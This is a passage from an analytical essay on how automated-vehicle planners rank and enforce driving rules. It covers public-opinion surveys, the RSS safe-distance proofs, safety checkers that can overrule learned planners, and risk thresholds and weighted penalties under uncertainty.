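He leans towards saving the larger group, arguing that people would choose this before they knew which group they would be in. Suppose a car must hit either one person or a group of five, and all six people are equally likely to be in each position. If the car always spares the group, each person has a one in six chance of being hit. If it picks at random, the chance is one in two. The weak point is the assumption that everyone's chances are equal. Someone who cycles to work alone will usually be the one person, and someone waiting at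 a crowded bus stop will usually be among the five. The policy therefore shifts risk from people at the bus stop to the cyclist, whereas the commission's argument required it to reduce everyone's risk equally.

Engineers may unknowingly settle the question that parliament left open when they choose a scoring formula. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for driving software, scores collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by adding up the kinetic energy involved for each person hit. Under this formula, hitting five people is worse than hitting one at the same speed. If the formula used the largest value instead of the sum, the two outcomes could tie.

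At the same impact speed, a heavier person absorbs more energy, so the formula also rates hitting an adult as worse than hitting a child unless the software assumes that everyone weighs the same. Kriebitz and colleagues list body size among personal characteristics, so a planner that estimated people's weight and used this formula could well break section 1e.

### Surveys of public opinion

If experts disagree about numbers, a government could ask the public. The best-known attempt is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad and colleagues published in 2018. It asked more than two million people what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident. The possible victims included children and old people, doctors and homeless people, in groups of different sizes.

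Kirchmair reports that most participants wanted the car to save five people even if one person died as a result. Bigman and Gray later criticised the method and tested a version in which people could also choose to treat both groups equally. Participants still preferred to save more lives. The original experiment also found significant preferences for some personal characteristics over others, which Rule 9 and section 1e forbid. According to Kirchmair, Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the experiment's creators, explained that the team included such comparisons to show how dangerous it is to rely purely on lay intuitions.

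An engineer who used the results as a specification would also need a car with far more information than real cars have, because the respondents knew who was on the road and who would die. Kirchmair contrasts their knowledge with image recognition software that identified an apple as an iPod because someone had stuck a label on it.

The design of the survey questions also matters. Philosophers invented the runaway trolley to study cases in which the number of people at risk stays the same but the moral judgment changes. Judith Jarvis Thomson noted that most people would let a bystander divert a trolley from five people towards one, but would not let him push a man off a bridge to stop it. A survey that varies only the people on the road can easily miss the circumstances that make the difference. Kirchmair nevertheless thinks lawmakers should take well-designed surveys seriously, since the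 public has to accept the result. That seems right as a check on the experts, but a majority's dislike of some group doesn't justify building that dislike into a car. The survey answers also don't help with ordinary decisions, such as how much room to leave a cyclist.

### Judgements of driving

Helou and colleagues (2021) asked people about ordinary driving instead. Their dataset, *The Reasonable Crowd*, contains 92 traffic scenarios with several possible paths for each. Annotators compared the paths two at a time, and the dataset records how many preferred each. The median annotator agreed with the overall preference about 84% of the time, so even a perfect specification would conflict with some people's preferences.

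Chang and colleagues used this dataset to check a rulebook they had written independently of it. The 19 rules they collected from earlier research have more than 10³⁵ possible orders, so they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. Their default order puts rules that directly affect safety first, then keeping to the road and the correct side, then keeping safe distances, then predictable behaviour, then precautions against possible future risks. Progress and passenger comfort come last, and the researchers left them out of the comparison because of limitations in the dataset.

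Chang and colleagues also tried fitting the order of the groups to the annotators' preferences. The procedure starts with the default order and measures how often it agrees with the annotators. It then tries swapping each pair of groups, keeps the swap that raises agreement the most, and repeats until no swap helps. A more restricted version swaps only neighbouring groups. They ran the procedure separately for each scenario, with the safety group fixed at the top.

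| Method | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| Helou and colleagues' rulebook with a decision tree | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression trained on the judgements | 79.1% |
| Chang and colleagues' default order | 80.9% |
| The same order with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
| Random forest trained on the judgements | 82.3% |
| Order tuned for each scenario, neighbouring swaps only | 85.1% |
| Order tuned for each scenario, any swaps | 86.0% |

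The first five results are too close to rank, since each has a margin of error of about two or three percentage points. Still, a readable list of priorities written without the data did about as well as statistical models trained on it, which is impressive.

The gain from tuning is less impressive than it looks. With one group fixed and two left out, the remaining four can be arranged in only 24 orders. The procedure picked the best order it could find for each scenario, apparently using the same judgements later used to measure its success. Some improvement was therefore almost certain, even if the annotators' preferences had been partly noise. A fairer test would tune the order on some scenarios and measure agreement on others.

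One of the swaps came from a scenario in which several pedestrians walk close to the car. The default order favours a lane change to restore the distance, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The procedure therefore ranked predictable behaviour above safe distances. Chang and colleagues suggest that a rule distinguishing who caused the violation could prevent the mistake. Such a rule would be better than the swap, which would also apply when the car itself had driven too close.

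The wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. By default, the whole car has to stay on the correct side of the road. When Chang and colleagues required only the car's centre to stay there, the rulebook gave a different result in 69 comparisons, and agreement fell from 81.0% to 79.0%. A car 1.8 metres wide behind the double-parked truck could cross the line by nearly 90 centimetres and still obey the reworded rule.

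An engineer can't use this dataset to decide whether the car should pass the truck, because the comparison left out progress. Under the default order the car would keep waiting, but Chang and colleagues expect priorities to change with context. For example, they suggest that an ambulance on duty might rank progress above the rules about the road. However, each exception requires another decision about when it applies, and a rulebook with a different order for every scene would be very hard for the public to read or challenge.

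### Publishing an order

Kriebitz and colleagues argue that the public sector should decide whether cars save a larger group over a smaller one, because companies "lack the moral legitimacy" to do so when ethics gives no clear answer. Kirchmair reaches the same conclusion from the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights. On his reading, the convention neither forbids nor requires cars to save the larger group, but the state has a duty to reduce deadly risks and can't leave the decision to manufacturers or car owners. When he wrote, the United States had no federal or state rules on such dilemmas.

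Manufacturers should be open about their priorities. A company whose planner uses an order has chosen one, even if nobody outside the company can read it. Mercedes drew criticism for its statement about protecting occupants, but the statement also led to a public rule against giving them priority. If the company had made the same choice in its code and said nothing, regulators might have had no reason to write that rule.

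Publishing the rules carries risks. Kriebitz and colleagues warn that openness can help hackers, and Manas and colleagues note that aggressive drivers could exploit cars that follow rules too strictly. But a company can publish its rules without its code, and drivers can discover that a car is timid by cutting in front of it. The more practical danger is that the published list reveals too little. If it puts human life at the top but omits the scoring formula, nobody outside the company can tell whether the number of victims affects the score, or what counts as being on the wrong side of the road.

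A legislature has the best claim to set the top priorities, including the choice between harming one person and harming five. It can't write all 200 rules, so manufacturers will have to fill in much of the rest, and they should publish their choices, including the formulas. A city could then look up how long the car behind the truck will wait before crossing the solid line, and change that time.

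## What can be proved about a car that follows rules?

Once a company has published a rule and its formula, other people can check whether the car obeys it. Suppose the rule is to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead at all times. Before the company sells the car, engineers can try to prove that the car's planner will never choose a path that breaks the rule. During a trip, a monitor in the car can check many times a second whether the car is obeying the rule. After the trip, an assessor can calculate from the recording how well the car complied.

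A proof covers every situation that a mathematical model allows, including ones nobody thought to test. In *model checking*, a program checks every state that the model can reach for violations of a rule. In *theorem proving*, people derive the result from definitions and a computer checks each step. Manas and colleagues cite examples of both. König and colleagues used model checking to compare a car's decisions with traffic rules written in temporal logic, and Rizaldi and colleagues verified a safe-distance rule in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. Either kind of proof applies to a real car only if the model describes the car and the road correctly.

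A monitor uses real measurements, but it covers only the trip in progress. The rule's time conditions also limit what it can detect. A single unsafe gap shows that a car has broken the rule "always keep a safe distance", but no trip of any length can show that the car will obey it forever. If the rule is "eventually pass the parked truck", the monitor can never report a violation, because the car might still pass later. Metric temporal logic solves this by adding deadlines, such as "pass the truck within 60 seconds".

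A score for a recorded trip can also show how close the car came to breaking the rule. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) describes a score based on the margin by which a car meets the required distance. If the rule requires 43 metres, a car whose smallest gap was 50 metres would score 7, and one whose smallest gap was 40 metres would score −3. A rulebook would give the first car 0, as it does every compliant car. Either score describes only one trip, so an assessor also needs statistics to predict future trips.

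### A formula for a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules designed to allow proofs about the cars that follow them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), they point out that no car can be guaranteed never to be in a collision. A car with traffic on all sides on a highway can't escape if the drivers around it steer into it.

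RSS therefore aims only to ensure that the car never causes a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues started from five common-sense rules and turned them into mathematics:

1. Don't hit someone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't take the right of way if others haven't given it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another one.

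For the first rule, the minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols have these meanings:

- d is the minimum gap between the front of the following car and the back of the car ahead.
- v₁ is the speed of the following car, and v₂ is the speed of the car ahead.
- ρ is the following car's response time, the longest delay before it starts to brake.
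- a is the most that the following car might accelerate during that delay.
- b₁ is the least braking that the following car will apply after the delay.
- b₂ is the hardest braking that the car ahead might apply.

The formula describes a worst case in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the following car speeds up for the whole response time and then brakes only at b₁. The first two terms are the distance the following car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the car ahead covers before it stops.

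Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The following car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the following car covers 10.4 metres before it starts to brake and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop, while the car ahead stops in 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

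If the following car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, its braking distance falls to 38.5 metres and the minimum gap to about 24 metres. The German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading, gives 36 metres at this speed. So RSS can be stricter or more lenient than the rule of thumb, depending on how hard the following car is assumed to brake.

### How the proof works

When the gap is smaller than d, the situation counts as dangerous and the following car must make a *proper response*. For up to ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that it must brake at b₁ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it must wait until the gap is safe before moving off.

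The proof uses induction, showing that each safe period leads to another. The car starts to move only when the gap is safe. While the gap stays safe, the cars can't collide, because they have to come dangerously close before they touch. If the gap becomes unsafe, it was still large enough the moment before, and the car now begins its proper response. The formula allows for the worst that can happen during that response, so the car either restores the gap or stops without a collision. The same argument applies to each later stretch of the trip. A car that follows the rule therefore never runs into the car ahead, provided the car ahead doesn't brake harder than b₂ or move backwards.

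A car can be too close to several vehicles at once. RSS sets an upper limit on its acceleration for each of them, and the car obeys the lowest. Since upper limits can't contradict one another, nobody has to rank these requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if a car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might then have to accelerate and brake at the same time. RSS avoids many other conflicts because none of its five rules covers solid lines or requires progress.

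If the car behind the double-parked truck pulls out into the oncoming lane, RSS uses a different formula. Two cars approaching each other in one lane must both brake, and the one on the wrong side of the road must brake harder. Suppose each travels at 10 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before. If the car on the wrong side brakes at 6 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s², they need a gap of at least 38 metres. Each new kind of scene needs its own definitions and proof. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023), for example, presented a framework for intersections.

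Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found a gap in the proof for following distance. The formula compares where the two cars stop. If the following car has better brakes, it may hit the car ahead while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is behind that of the car ahead.

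The formula can give too small a gap when the following car brakes harder than the car ahead. If the braking rates in the first example are swapped, so that b₁ is 8 m/s² and b₂ is 4 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the following car gains 0.9 metres on the car ahead during the response time and another 1.5 metres before it has slowed to the same speed, so it needs a gap of about 2.4 metres. The original proof assumed that b₁ was smaller than b₂, but mentioned this only in passing. Koopman and colleagues added a formula for the missing case.

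In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, to prove that both distance rules are safe. They state the condition on the brakes as one of the model's starting assumptions. They also proved that, under the same assumptions, any shorter distance could lead to a collision. They left sideways movement for later work.

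### What the proof takes for granted

The value of b₂ is a guess, because the following car can't inspect the brakes of the car ahead. Koopman and colleagues add that owners can fit better brakes or tyres. To be certain, an engineer could set b₂ to infinity, which treats every moving car as stationary. The gap in the first example would then grow from 43 to 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that normal traffic couldn't flow this way, and they want regulators to set reasonable values.

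IEEE 2846, a standard published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in April 2022, covers part of this work. According to the working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, the standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, which developers must consider in a given set of scenarios. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on finding values for these assumptions. A developer can use IEEE 2846 to show which behaviour by others its model allows for. However, the standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that compliance doesn't guarantee the safety of the overall system.

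The proof also relies on how hard the car itself can brake, which varies with the condition of the car and the road. Koopman and colleagues list hot or wet brakes, worn tyres, downhill slopes and bends, where the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, as things that can reduce braking. They also describe a car that brakes on a cleared strip of a snowy road while the car behind it is on ice. If the following car in the first example keeps its 43-metre gap but can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4, in the worst case it hits the car ahead at about 39 km/h.

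Planning for ice everywhere would require enormous gaps between cars. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate a minimum distance of about 40 metres when both have good grip and almost 700 metres when the following car is on ice. They propose dividing the operational design domain into small regions, such as dry flat roads and icy hills, and proving safety separately in each. These narrower proofs are more useful, but the car has to detect which region it is in, and if it fails to detect ice it will rely on the wrong proof.

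The software must also do what the model does. Strauss and Mitsch translated a verified controller into Python code and proved that the translation preserves the controller's safety. Their proof still treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact.

They also derived a monitor from the model. At each step it checks whether the measured distances, speeds and accelerations fit what the model allows. In one simulated test, a faulty controller let the following car accelerate for one time step too long, and the monitor raised an alarm early enough that a proper response could still have prevented the collision. But if the monitor raises an alarm because the car ahead has just braked harder than b₂, it may be too late to prevent a collision.

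The assumption most likely to fail without anyone noticing is that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. For example, a car might be travelling at 10 m/s towards a pedestrian standing in its lane 25 metres away. With the first example's values for response time, acceleration and braking, the car needs at most 22 metres to stop, so it would stop in time if it detected her. If its perception software misses her, the planner's list of objects is empty, so every distance rule counts as satisfied and the car drives on and hits her.

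Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car won't cause a collision if it has correct information, others behave as assumed and it responds properly. This crash doesn't contradict the theorem, because the car didn't have correct information.

The other two kinds of check can fail in the same way. A monitor that reads the same list of objects reports full compliance until the impact, and a score calculated from the car's own log is perfect. To find the mistake, an assessor needs an independent record, such as video in which people have marked every pedestrian. Hasuo mentions research on rules that tolerate perception errors. A larger gap can make up for a distance measurement that is off by a metre, but it can't protect a pedestrian who isn't on the list.

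### A checker that can overrule the planner

Proving that a complete automated driving system obeys RSS is hard even with perfect perception. According to Hasuo, this is because the controller combines machine learning with complicated numerical optimisation, and because a complete proof would need a rule for every kind of scene the car might meet.

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty with a *simplex architecture*, which adds two simple components to the complex planner. The first is a decision module that checks the safety condition, for example whether the gap is larger than d, and lets the planner drive while the condition holds. When the car is about to violate the condition, the module hands control to the second component, a basic controller that only carries out the proper response. The planner can resume driving once the gap is safe again.

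Engineers then only have to verify the two simple components, by proving that the decision module switches in time and that the basic controller's response avoids a collision. If both proofs succeed, the result holds whatever the planner proposes, so the planner can be a neural network that nobody fully understands. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, developed a logic for proofs about such arrangements, including ones with fallbacks, and applied it to a car pulling over.

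The proof covers only scenes that have a written rule. In other scenes, Hasuo explains, the car relies on the planner's best effort. Verifying the checker also doesn't improve the planner. A bad planner could trigger the proper response every few minutes, and Hasuo warns that these responses can be harsh. The checker also needs information about the road, and if that comes from the planner's perception software, both will miss any pedestrian the software fails to detect.

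In effect, the checker imposes two levels of priority, with its safety condition above all of the planner's objectives. That is enough to stop the car behind the truck from pulling out in front of a cyclist it has detected. The checker can't decide whether an empty road justifies crossing the solid line, because both waiting and crossing satisfy its condition.

### Rule checks on learned planners

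According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the evidence that learned driving systems are safe comes mostly from benchmarks, and formal verification of these systems is much less developed. Practical systems will probably need something to monitor or constrain the learned planner while it drives, according to the survey. Research on this is at an early stage. One approach is *shielding*, which uses formal verification to keep a learned system within safe bounds. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on shielding, claims the first use of the technique for collision avoidance in realistic driving simulators.

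Developers can also build safety requirements into the planner itself. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) does this both in training and while the planner generates a path. On the NAVSIM benchmark, this method had 48% fewer catastrophic failures than an existing planner, but it provides no separate component that an engineer could verify independently of the network.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) leaves the learned driver unchanged and adds a guard that checks each command just before the car carries it out. The guard has five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at high speed. The first four each set an upper limit on the throttle and brake command, which ranges from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). If the learned driver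 outputs 0.6, the red light rule allows at most 0.1 and the obstacle rule allows at most −0.3, the car brakes at −0.3. As in RSS, the strictest limit applies and the rules need no ranking.

In simulated tests focused on rare situations, the guard raised the task completion rate by 15% and reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53%. The guard gets most of its information about the scene from the network it is checking. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues partly make up for this with radar, which the guard uses to search the planned path for any solid object, even one the network can't classify.

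A guard that brakes for every obstacle near the planned path could leave the car stuck behind something like the double-parked truck. So when the network is clearly planning to go round an obstacle, the guard checks a narrower strip of road and lets the car proceed. This is sensible, but it means the guard relies on the plan it is supposed to check.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) applies the same check to two planners, one based on rules and the other largely learned. The check rejects any path that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds. If both paths fail, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s². If both pass, a scoring formula chooses between them. On nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded traffic, each planner caused 25 at-fault collisions on its own, and the combined system caused 16.

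Some of the improvement may come from harder braking, whose effect Le Large and colleagues measured together with that of the new check. The planners' own emergency checks worked only below 5 m/s and braked at about 4 m/s². Failure to detect pedestrians can't explain the remaining 16 collisions, because planners tested on nuPlan receive correct information about the objects around them (*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, 2026).

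One weakness of the check is that its forecast assumes every other vehicle will keep its present velocity. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 8 metres apart. The forecast gap stays at 8 metres, so the path passes. If the car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s² and the following car brakes equally hard half a second later, they will collide, because the following car needed a gap of 10 metres. With the first example's values, RSS requires 43 metres, so it would have rejected the 8-metre gap. But it would also reject a gap of 40 metres, which is two seconds of travel at that speed and which many drivers would consider safe.

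## What happens to a priority order when outcomes are uncertain?

A rulebook scores a complete course of events, but a car choosing its path can at best estimate the probabilities of what other road users will do. The probability of a collision is never exactly zero, since another driver can hit a stationary car.

Uncertain outcomes are a serious problem for a strict priority order, in which lower rules only break ties. If the top rule scores each manoeuvre by its collision probability, two manoeuvres almost never tie, so the lower rules on lanes, progress and comfort almost never affect the decision.

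Suppose that passing the double-parked truck carries a collision probability of 1.00 in a million. Waiting ten minutes for the truck to leave carries 0.99 in a million, because a driver coming up behind may fail to stop. Under a strict order, the car waits to reduce the risk by one in a hundred million. On average, cars would have to wait a hundred million times to prevent one collision, or about 1,900 years in total. No car can estimate its risk that precisely, so a 2% error in one estimate could reverse the decision. Better estimates wouldn't solve the problem, because a strict order considers lower priorities only when the higher ones are tied, and exact ties would become even rarer.

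### Thresholds, tolerances and weights

The simplest repair is a fixed threshold. If any collision probability up to 2 in a million counts as full compliance, passing and waiting both score zero, the "make progress" rule breaks the tie, and the car passes. If the engineer keeps the same priority order but sets the threshold at 0.995 in a million, the car waits.

With a threshold, the car also has no reason to reduce a risk that is already below the limit. It would choose a path with a risk of 1.9 in a million over one with 0.1 in a million if the safer path took a second longer. The engineer could add a second collision rule for the remaining risk, but ranking it above progress would again let any reduction in risk, however small, outweigh any delay. A rule ranked below progress would almost never affect the choice, because it would apply only when paths tied on progress.

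Another repair is to ignore small differences. Suppose the engineer treats two collision risks as tied if they differ by no more than 0.015 in a million, and lets the shorter delay break the tie. The car has three options:

| Option | Collision probability, per million | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pass now | 1.00 | none |
| Wait ten minutes | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| Wait twenty minutes | 0.98 | 20 minutes |

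Passing now beats waiting ten minutes, because the risks differ by only 0.01, which is within the tolerance, and passing is quicker. Waiting ten minutes beats waiting twenty for the same reason. But waiting twenty minutes beats passing now, because it lowers the risk by 0.02, which is more than the tolerance. The preferences form a circle, so the planner has no best choice.

The planner could avoid the circle by finding the lowest risk and taking the quickest option within 0.015 of it. With all three options available, it would wait ten minutes, but without the twenty-minute option it would pass at once, so its choice depends on an option it doesn't take. Sorting risks into fixed levels, as Halder and colleagues do with rule scores, prevents both problems, but risks of 0.99 and 1.00 may then fall on opposite sides of a boundary that somebody had to choose.

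A weighted sum allows trade-offs directly. If the planner minimizes delay in minutes plus a weight *W* times the collision probability, passing and waiting score equally when *W* is a billion minutes, or about 1,900 years of delay per collision. The car passes if the weight is lower and waits if it is higher. This makes the exchange rate between injuries and delay explicit, which many people would dislike. A threshold also implies an exchange rate, and a stranger one, because it allows no delay for reducing a risk just below the threshold and unlimited delay for reducing a risk just above it.

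### Risk-aware rulebooks

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, built thresholds into the rulebook itself. Each rule *r* gets a risk measure ρ and a threshold γ. For a planned path τ, the rule's violation score is uncertain, because it depends on what other people do. The risk measure reduces this range of possible scores to one number, and the new score is

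r_risk(τ) = max{ρ(r(τ)) − γ, 0}

The new score is zero if the risk is within the threshold, and otherwise equals the excess. Wongpiromsarn lists four common risk measures:

- The expected value is the average score, weighted by probability.
- The worst case is the highest possible score.
- Value at risk at 99% is the lowest number that the score stays at or below with at least 99% probability.
- Conditional value at risk at 99% is, roughly, the average score in the worst 1% of cases.

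Wongpiromsarn proved that this construction never produces circular preferences. Each path's score on each rule doesn't depend on the other paths, so the ordinary rulebook definition can rank the results. The tolerance produced circular preferences because it applied to pairs of options.

The method also accounts for how the car's behaviour affects what others do. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second on a two-lane road, with pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If the car slows down, some of them may think it is yielding and step out. With the example's invented probabilities, a car that keeps its speed has a 0.1% chance of hitting somebody. If it brakes gently, the chance rises to 1%, although the impact is slower. In the example, the car avoids a collision if it brakes hard and stops, or if it keeps its speed and moves 1 metre out of its lane.

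The collision rule's score is the square of the impact speed, which is 225 at full speed and 175 after gentle braking. Of these two paths, keeping speed has the lower expected score (0.225 against 1.75), but gentle braking has the lower worst-case score (175 against 225). Value at risk at 99% is zero for both, and would still be zero if the impacts were twice as fast, because it does not reflect the severity of the rarest cases.

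The priority order puts collisions first, lane keeping second, and traffic flow and comfort below that. With this order unchanged, each of the four paths can come out best:

| Risk measure for collisions | Collision threshold | Lane threshold | Best path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk at 99.9% | 0 | 0 | Keep speed |
| Worst case | 200 | 0 | Brake gently |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | Brake hard and stop |
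| Worst case | 0 | 1 metre | Keep speed and move over |

The first row allows one collision in every thousand such encounters, which would be far too high a rate on a real street. The company could still truthfully publish a priority order that puts pedestrians' safety first.

The last two paths have zero risk because the model is simple, with only four kinds of pedestrian behaviour and no oncoming traffic. A footnote describes the real incident in Romania that prompted the example, in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road. In a more realistic model, no path would have an expected collision score of exactly zero, so the original objection would apply again if the threshold were zero.

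Wongpiromsarn suggests that a designer could start with a regulator's rulebook for judging completed trips, then add a risk measure and a threshold to each rule for planning. This is a practical way to connect public rules with a company's planner. But if the regulator leaves these additions to the designer, the designer will make most of the choices that determined the result in the pedestrian example.

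### Planning with thresholds

Risk measures slow the search for a good path, because calculating the risk of even one path may require simulating how other drivers would respond to it. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents a search method for this problem.

The method works through the rules from the top. If some plans meet a rule's threshold, it keeps those and moves on to the next rule. If none do, it looks for the plans that exceed the threshold by the least. To search efficiently, it divides the set of possible plans into boxes and calculates the risk of the plan at the centre of each box. Suppose that risk is 5 and the engineer knows that no plan in the box has a risk that differs from it by more than 1. Every plan in the box then has a risk between 4 and 6. If the method has already found a plan with a risk of 3, it can discard the box. Otherwise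 it can cut the box in half and check each part.

The planner can stop searching at any time. It then has a plan and, for each rule, a limit on how much lower the excess risk could have been among the plans still under consideration. On a test problem with a known answer, a simple search over a grid of 900 points found a comparably good plan but provided no such limit.

Wongpiromsarn also simulated a car merging at 15 metres per second between two other cars, whose drivers might respond promptly, late, weakly or not at all. Avoiding collisions ranked first, then not making the driver behind brake hard, then keeping a three-second gap to the cars in front and behind, and finally comfort. For every rule except comfort, risk was the average violation in the worst cases.

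Much depended on the thresholds, which could allow outcomes that few readers of the priority order would guess. The threshold for the three-second rule was a shortfall of 2 seconds, so an average gap of 1 second in the worst cases counted as full compliance. The collision threshold was an average overlap of 1.5 centimetres between the two vehicles' outlines in the worst cases. If "worst cases" meant the worst 5%, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash with a half-metre overlap would add only 1 centimetre to that average and could still be acceptable.

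The search took about 0.01 milliseconds on the collision rule because the threshold was already met at the first check. The starting plan exceeded the threshold for the rear driver's braking by 0.28 metres per second squared, and the search removed this excess within 0.66 milliseconds. It reached its final plan within the first 22 of about 50 milliseconds.

These times leave out the risk calculations, and the search needed about 370 of them. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces the simulation in practice, which would make the plan depend on another learned component. The guarantee also requires a limit on how fast risk can change from one plan to another. In the merging test, Wongpiromsarn estimated this limit from samples and increased it as a precaution, so the guarantee there is weaker than a mathematical proof.

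### Tiered penalties

Weights are easier to use in real time, because the planner needs to solve only one problem at each step. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research controller from Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. The controller plans the next three seconds, carries out the first tenth of a second, and then plans again.

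Hajieghrary and colleagues' controller sorts nine kinds of rule into four tiers, for safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. It squares the violation in each tier and multiplies it by 100 million, 100,000, 100 or 1, respectively. Even collision avoidance is enforced through a penalty, so the controller can give up a little safety margin to reduce other penalties. They therefore call this a priority bias rather than a strict order.

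The weights determine the size of these trades. The collision rule requires a distance of 3 metres from other road users, measured between centres, and scores the shortfall in the squared distance. At any one time step, coming 1.7 millimetres too close carries the same penalty as driving 1.1 km/h over the speed limit, and coming 10 centimetres too close carries the same penalty as driving about 67 km/h over it. The controller therefore gives up only tiny amounts of distance to keep to the speed limit, which is much more sensible than never giving up even a millimetre.

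In 150 simulated scenarios based on Waymo recordings, the controller complied with 16 safety and regulatory rules 93.6% of the time, about the same as the recorded human drivers. Two simpler planners complied 91.8% and 91.5% of the time. But the controller did worse than the humans on some individual rules. For example, its compliance was 2.9 percentage points lower on the rule about staying off surfaces that aren't meant for driving.

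The researchers also tested whether the tiers mattered. Equal weights of 10,000 lowered average compliance with the 16 rules by about 0.9 percentage points, and equal weights of 100 million lowered it by about 1 point, so the improvement didn't come simply from large penalties. The improvement was small, however, and the estimated gap between the tiered controller and the human drivers was uncertain by about as much.

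The controller records how far it relaxes each rule, so an engineer can check this afterwards. It relaxed the collision rule in 2.5% of time steps, the road-edge rule in 4.9% and the speed limit in 1.6%. The road-edge rule is in a higher tier than the speed limit, so the tiers don't guarantee that lower rules are relaxed more often.

A typical plan took 28 milliseconds to calculate, but the slowest took 5.74 seconds. With a 90-millisecond limit on the solver, the longest time fell to 104 milliseconds, and the controller had to use an unfinished plan in about 12% of cases.

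These tests provide little evidence about uncertain outcomes. The simulator gave the controller the true positions of other road users, and the controller assumed they would keep their current velocity. The controller's penalties apply to predicted distances, so an unlikely collision can receive the same penalty as a likely one.

### When weights give the same answer as a strict order

In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) worked out when a weighted sum gives exactly the same plan as a strict order. This depends on the shape of the penalty.

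Suppose a car gains 1 point for every unit by which it exceeds some limit. If the penalty is *w* points per unit and *w* is above 1, exceeding the limit is a net loss, so the car stays within it. If the penalty is instead *w* times the square of the excess, the car scores highest by exceeding the limit by 1/(2*w*), which shrinks as *w* grows but never reaches zero. The tiered controller uses squared penalties, so it can't exactly reproduce a strict order when the car would gain from exceeding a rule's limit in this way.

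In one of the paper's examples, a planner chooses two numbers *x* and *y* between 0 and 10 to make 2*x* + *y* as large as possible. The higher rule is *x* + *y* ≤ 8, and the lower rule is *x* ≤ 3. The strict order gives *x* = 3 and *y* = 5. From there, the planner can gain 1 point either by raising *y* by 1, which breaks the higher rule by one unit, or by raising *x* by 1 and lowering *y* by 1, which breaks the lower rule by one unit. Any two penalty weights above 1 therefore give the same answer as the strict order, even if the lower rule has the larger weight.

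Engineers need large ratios between weights less often than they tend to assume. The researchers calculated weights for 11 types of driving scene in the nuPlan simulator. In nine of them, the weights for safety, law and comfort were nearly equal, whereas the usual ratio was 100:10:1. Where the calculation set a lower limit on the comfort weight, that limit was about 89, compared with the usual weight of 10. The higher rule still needs a larger weight if the car can satisfy the lower rule only by breaking the higher one by the same amount.

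The guarantee is also short-lived, because it covers one mathematically simple (convex) planning problem, and the problem changes as the car moves. No weighting stayed valid for a whole drive, and a weighting typically failed by the next planning step. Hajieghrary and colleagues therefore propose watching for signs that the weights have stopped working and, when they appear, solving the strict order in full, but their monitor detected only some of the failures.

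If the top rule minimises collision probability without a threshold, the car behind the truck will wait ten minutes to avoid a collision risk of one in a hundred million. Using a weighted sum instead doesn't change this if the sum is guaranteed always to reproduce the strict order.

### Who bears the risk

The truck example so far compares only total collision probabilities. Passing puts most of the risk on an oncoming cyclist, while waiting puts most of it on the people in the car and the driver behind. A collision with the cyclist would probably also cause much worse injuries. If that collision did ten times as much harm, waiting would prevent far more harm than the one-in-a-hundred-million difference in collision probability suggests.

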